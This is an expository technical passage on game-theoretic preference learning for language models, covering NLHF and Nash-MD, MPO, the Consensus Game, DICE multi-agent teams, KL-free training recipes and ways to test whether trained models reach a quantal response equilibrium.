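A single score per response can't represent cyclic preferences. In Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), Munos and colleagues therefore replace the reward model with a preference model, which gives the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. Two players each submit a response, and each player's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response to the other player's. The two payoffs add up to 1, so subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum.

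In their example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the population has three equally common types of people. One type prefers y₂ to y₁, another prefers y₁ to y₃, and the third prefers y₃ to y₂. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs, so across the population y₂ beats y₁, y₁ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₂, each two-thirds of the time. This is rock-paper-scissors with smaller stakes, and its only Nash equilibrium gives each answer a probability of one-third.

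NLHF also penalizes each player's KL divergence from a reference model ρ. At the equilibrium of the penalized game,

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/α),

where P(y ≻ π) is the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from π. The players have the same reference and symmetric payoffs, so they have the same equilibrium policy, and a single model can play both sides. Munos and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is unique. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, identify it as a QRE.

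The table shows the equilibrium for a reference model that gives y₁ a probability of 0.8. The last column gives the win rate of the best single answer against each policy.

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Win rate of the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 61.7% |
| α = 1 | 0.798 | 0.113 | 0.089 | 61.8% |
| α = 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.300 | 0.067 | 59.4% |
| α = 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.372 | 0.290 | 50.8% |
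| Nash equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 50.0% |

At α = 0.1, the model still gives y₁ almost twice as often as it would at the Nash equilibrium, only because the reference model did. An opponent that always answers y₂ beats it 59 percent of the time.

Munos and colleagues use the example to argue that NLHF represents diverse preferences better than RLHF does. If the type that prefers y₂ to y₁ becomes slightly less common, a reward model trained on all pairs equally gives y₁ the highest score, and a language model that maximizes this score always answers y₁. If that type becomes slightly more common instead, the language model always answers y₂. The Nash equilibrium barely changes in either case.

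This contrast is much weaker when RLHF includes its usual KL penalty. If the first type's share falls by 3 percentage points, the Bradley–Terry scores of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are about 0.03, −0.03 and 0. With a uniform reference and α = 0.1, the best RLHF policy gives them probabilities of 44, 24 and 32 percent, compared with 35, 33 and 32 percent in the preference game. The RLHF policy is still more sensitive to the change in population, but it no longer switches abruptly from one answer to another.

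### How Nash-MD finds the equilibrium

The algorithm of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD, is a variant of mirror descent. With step size η, each update has two steps.

1. Mix the current policy π with the reference: m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ηα) ρ(y)^(ηα).
2. Raise the probability of answers that do well against this mixture: the new policy is proportional to m(y) exp(η P(y ≻ m)).

Ordinary mirror descent on the penalized game starts each update from the same mixture but compares answers with the current policy instead of the mixture.

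The theorem's step size makes ηα equal to 1 in the first update, 2/3 in the second, and less in each later update. In the example with α = 0.1, the first mixture is the reference, and the update gives (0.694, 0.279, 0.027). The second mixture is (0.788, 0.145, 0.067), and the update gives (0.669, 0.300, 0.030). The target is (0.633, 0.300, 0.067).

After T updates, the KL divergence of the current policy from the equilibrium is at most 8/(α²(T + 1)). At α = 0.1, this bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. The theorem for magnetic mirror descent guarantees the same accuracy after 70 updates from this reference policy. Both figures are upper bounds on the number of updates needed.

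Nash-MD's step size has to shrink because the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference. With a constant step size, Nash-MD can only settle at a policy that is a best response to this mixture, and such a policy is generally not a best response to itself. Nash-MD-PG, the version for neural networks, has the same problem because it gives the reference a constant weight β in the mixture. Its fixed point is the regularized equilibrium at β = 0, where the model plays against itself, and a best response to the reference at β = 1. In the example with α = 0.1, setting β = 0.25 moves the fixed point only slightly, to (0.638, 0.311, 0.051).

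Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize online posts using several values of β, and a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the summaries. The model trained with β = 0.125 beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8 percent of comparisons and the self-play model in 59.2 percent. The model trained only against the reference beat the reference 94.3 percent of the time but lost to the β = 0.125 model 83.7 percent of the time. The researchers don't claim that NLHF is better than RLHF, since the two methods used different learned models and they didn't tune the settings. These win rates also don't measure distance from equilibrium. The self-play version lost to other versions even though, unlike them, it has the regularized equilibrium as its fixed point.

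### Removing the reference's pull

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) object in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that the equilibrium of the penalized game doesn't reflect people's true preferences. Their method (MPO) combines magnetic mirror descent with a moving reference. In theory, it solves the regularized game in each round, as R-NaD does, and so approaches the Nash equilibrium of the original game.

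To save memory, the practical version uses one frozen copy of the model as both the reference and the opponent, and replaces the copy after a fixed number of updates. In each round between replacements, the model therefore learns a best response to a fixed opponent instead of finding an equilibrium. If each round runs to convergence, the new policy is proportional to π(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/α), where π is the frozen copy. This is multiplicative weights with step size 1/α, which spirals away from a mixed Nash equilibrium. Ending each round early only makes the steps smaller.

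The table compares the two versions in the three-answer example, starting from the reference (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) with α = 0.1.

| Round | Equilibrium found in each round | KL from Nash | Best response to a frozen copy | KL from Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.63, 0.30, 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.69, 0.28, 0.03 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.36, 0.54, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35, 0.64, 0.01 | 0.93 |

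The convergence theorem therefore doesn't cover the implementation that Wang and colleagues describe, at least for preferences that form a cycle. Horwitz and colleagues list MPO among the methods that target the equilibrium with a fixed reference, but MPO is designed with a reference that moves.

MPO improved models in experiments. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on safety prompts and scored its responses with a separate cost model, where lower scores mean safer responses. On one set of prompts, the score fell from 6.37 before training to −11.38 after three rounds. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play reached only −4.18, and fixing the reference also gave worse results than moving it. But these results don't show that the policies approached a Nash equilibrium, because moving the reference also lets the model move further from its starting point,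 which helps whenever there is a clear direction of improvement, as there is for safety. In a broader test with Llama-3-8B, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 33.16 to 33.95 over four rounds.

Other methods follow the theory more closely. *COMAL* (2024) runs a solver for the regularized game in each round before resetting the reference, and its current policy provably converges to a Nash equilibrium. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) instead targets the equilibrium of the penalized game and converges to it at a linear rate. Like the predictive methods for zero-sum games, it needs two successive iterations per update, and its analysis assumes a tabular policy.

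A few methods don't use a reference penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) omits it for preference games but doesn't show that its convergence rate is the best possible. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) omits it for zero-sum games more generally, using Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, which raise the probability of actions that earn more than the player's average payoff.

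It isn't clear that developers should want the unpenalized equilibrium. Munos and colleagues include the penalty because the preference model may be more accurate for responses similar to the reference model's, and because the reference model may be known to be safe. A Nash equilibrium of a learned preference model can exploit that model's errors. Removing the penalty brings the trained model closer to people's preferences only if the preference model remains accurate for responses unlike the reference model's.

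Horwitz and colleagues change the payoff instead of the penalty. They replace the average win rate with a risk measure, as in the risk-averse QRE that Gonzales and colleagues use, because a response that some people love and others hate can have the same average as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. The game stays symmetric, so one model can still play both sides. Their main version accounts for risk from the opponent's choice of response, so it penalizes responses that lose badly to some others. The framework can also account for disagreement among people, but only if the developer applies the risk measure to the people as well. In their experiments, safety improved with no statistically significant loss in win rate.

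### Equilibrium search while generating an answer

A language model can also play a game without further training. In the Consensus Game, which Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2023, the players are two ways of querying the same model. The generator receives a random instruction to give either a correct or an incorrect answer, and picks an answer from a list of candidates. The discriminator sees the answer but not the instruction, and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both players score if the guess is right.

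Without a penalty, this game has many equilibria, including some in which the players agree to label a false answer correct. The algorithm therefore penalizes each player for deviating from the model's original answers and judgments, using an update similar to piKL-Hedge. It then uses the resulting policies to rank the candidate answers. Jacob and colleagues reported that this method let the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA outperform much larger models on several benchmarks.

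The game is cooperative, so the uniqueness results for zero-sum games don't apply. Suppose the generator slightly favors answer A, giving it with probability 0.55 when asked for a correct answer and 0.45 when asked for an incorrect one. The discriminator favors B, judging A correct with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. At α = 0.1, the game has one equilibrium in which both favor A and another in which both favor B. Learning in small steps from the original policies leads to the equilibrium favoring B, because the discriminator's preference is stronger. The generator and discriminator, which are the same model used in two ways, therefore agree on the correct answer only if the more confident of them favored it at the start.

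### Teams of language models

In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply entropy regularization to teams of language-model agents. They argue that such teams are often unstable because there are several self-consistent ways of working together and nothing selects one. Their heterogeneous QRE lets the temperature vary across agents and situations. It is unique if the lowest temperature exceeds a constant that measures how strongly the agents affect one another.

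They illustrate this with a coordination game in which two players earn 1 each for matching on the first action and 0.7 each for matching on the second. The game has three QREs at low temperatures and only one above about α = 0.261. Just above this value, each player chooses the first action about 97 percent of the time and earns about 0.95. Making the QRE unique lowers payoffs only slightly here because one way of coordinating pays more than the other, whereas both pay the same in the earlier coordination game.

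In the main experiments, a coordinator sends a message of up to 70 tokens to three other models, which answer independently. The coordinator then combines their answers. Xie and colleagues built two versions.

- DICE-PC leaves the language models unchanged. It learns the value of different generation settings, such as the sampling temperature and whether a model may use tools, and chooses among them by softmax.
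- DICE-FT fine-tunes the models with a PPO-style objective and an entropy bonus for each token. The coefficient switches between 0.01 and 0.1 according to how uncertain a frozen reference model is about the next token.

The theory guarantees little at these coefficients. In the two-player game above, three QREs remain even at α = 0.1. DICE-FT also adds standardized returns to its advantages, so its coefficients aren't temperatures in units of reward. For the large benchmarks, Xie and colleagues could not estimate how strongly the agents affect one another, so they treat the uniqueness condition as a design principle and monitor KL divergence as an indirect sign of stability.

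They checked the condition directly only in a text version of Hanabi, using two frozen models with small trainable decision layers. The lowest temperature exceeded the estimated constant by about 0.074, and learning converged with the entropy bonus but oscillated without it. However, that margin requires a lowest temperature of at least 0.074, while the paper says this experiment followed the default schedule, which goes down to 0.01. This discrepancy makes the main evidence for uniqueness hard to interpret.

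Across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC scored an average of 4.3 percentage points higher than comparable methods, and DICE-FT scored 8.5 points higher. Part of the gain comes from using several agents and choosing among repeated attempts. The next table separates these effects for DICE-PC.

| System | Average score, one attempt | Average score, eight attempts with selection |
|---|---|---|
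| Three agents with fixed settings | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| DICE-PC | 79.8% | 81.2% |

Learning the settings added 1.3 points with one attempt and 1.8 with eight. A single model with one attempt averaged 76.4 percent. These scores show that the learned settings help, but they don't show whether selecting a unique equilibrium is the reason.

The cooperative cooking game Overcooked tests shared conventions more directly. DICE-FT with three 8-billion-parameter models scored 114.4 with its training partners and 114.9 with new ones. GPT-4-Turbo's score fell from 182.7 to 144.0 with new partners but was still higher than DICE-FT's, so a small drop with new partners doesn't imply strong play.

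### Recipes without a KL term

Several recent recipes for training reasoning models leave out the KL penalty. ByteDance and Tsinghua University dropped it from DAPO, their 2025 method, because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Mistral AI also dropped it for its 2025 model Magistral, partly to avoid running a reference model. DeepSeek kept a small penalty for R1-Zero, with a coefficient of 0.001, but replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps.

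These recipes train one model on rewards for correct answers, so no equilibrium is involved. But if such a recipe is used for self-play with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, the objective lacks the term that produces a regularized equilibrium. PPO-style clipping doesn't replace that term, because it only limits the size of each update. Without the term, the current policy in a zero-sum game may circle a Nash equilibrium instead of converging.

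A limit on total KL divergence lies between these cases. DICE-FT uses such a limit, rejecting updates that take a model too far from its pretrained version. The limit doesn't affect the fixed point while the model stays well within it. Once the model reaches the limit, the limit acts like a penalty whose weight depends on the rewards and isn't set by the developer.

### Sampling temperature and training temperature

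Users of a language model can set a sampling temperature s, which raises each next-token probability to the power 1/s and rescales the results to sum to one. A separate parameter, α, sets the weight of the penalty or bonus during training. DICE-PC uses softmax with temperature α to choose settings that include s.

For one player with fixed payoffs and a uniform reference, training at temperature α and then sampling at temperature s gives the same policy as training at αs. This equivalence doesn't hold in a game, because training at αs would also have changed the other player's policy. In the two-by-two game of the earlier sections, training at α = 1 gives first-action probabilities of 0.489 and 0.391. If both players then sample at s = 0.2, these become 0.444 and 0.098, and exploitability rises from 0.195 to about 0.69. Training at α = 0.2 would have given 0.418 and 0.387, and an exploitability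 of 0.063. Making trained policies less random can therefore move them further from a Nash equilibrium.

With a non-uniform reference, lowering s also exaggerates the differences between the reference's probabilities. For responses of several tokens, sharpening each token's distribution isn't the same as sharpening the distribution over whole responses. Suppose a model begins with A or B equally often, and A has one possible continuation while B has ten equally likely ones. Sampling tokens at s = 0.5 still gives A half the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses and rescaling them would give A 91 percent of the time.

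### Testing for equilibrium in language models

In 2025, Jingru Jia and colleagues fitted truncated QRE to the choices that 22 language models made in games. In this version of QRE, developed by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, players can underestimate others.

A good fit to a softmax curve doesn't show that a model is playing a QRE, because a QRE also requires correct beliefs about the other player. Suppose a language model plays as the row player in the two-by-two game and chooses its first action 62 percent of the time. This is the softmax response at α = 1 if the model expects the column player to choose each action half the time. But at a QRE in which both players have the same temperature, the row player never chooses its first action more than about 52 percent of the time. A researcher therefore also has to observe the opponent's policy to tell whether the model is playing a QRE.

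The test is even weaker when the payoffs are unknown. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study how to infer payoffs from the play of two opponents at a logit QRE with a known temperature. If the players have m and n actions, their policies provide m + n − 2 equations. With ten actions each, there are 18 equations for 100 payoffs, so many payoff tables fit the same play unless the researcher assumes more structure.

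With trained models, the experimenter can know the payoffs from the rules of the game, α from the developer's settings, and ρ from sampling the frozen reference model. The equilibrium equations then predict the policies with no free parameters, so the objection that QRE can fit any data does not apply.

1. Choose a small zero-sum game and estimate how often the reference model picks each action. If the model reasons in text first, ρ(a) is the total probability that it ends up choosing a. The best-response formula still holds as long as the penalty covers the whole transcript and only the action affects the payoff.
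2. Calculate the regularized equilibrium before training.
3. Train two separate copies against each other with a fixed reference and no advantage normalization, until their policies stop changing.
4. Sample at s = 1 and compare the action frequencies with the prediction. Then repeat with other values of α.

A stricter test would penalize only one model. If only the row model in the two-by-two game has a KL penalty toward a uniform reference, with α = 1, the earlier calculation predicts that its policy will stay at the Nash value of 0.4 and the column model's will move to 0.319. An analysis that treats the row model as a single agent with fixed payoffs would not predict this.

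Ota and colleagues ran this kind of test on a small reinforcement learner, comparing KLENT's policy with the calculated AQRE of the count-up game. The Hanabi experiment by Xie and colleagues comes close to such a test for language models. Their updates moved the policies in nearly the same direction as the softmax response, but they calculated that response from the agents' own learned values. The agreement therefore shows that the updates follow the softmax rule, but doesn't show whether the policies match an independently calculated equilibrium. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full test on a language model.
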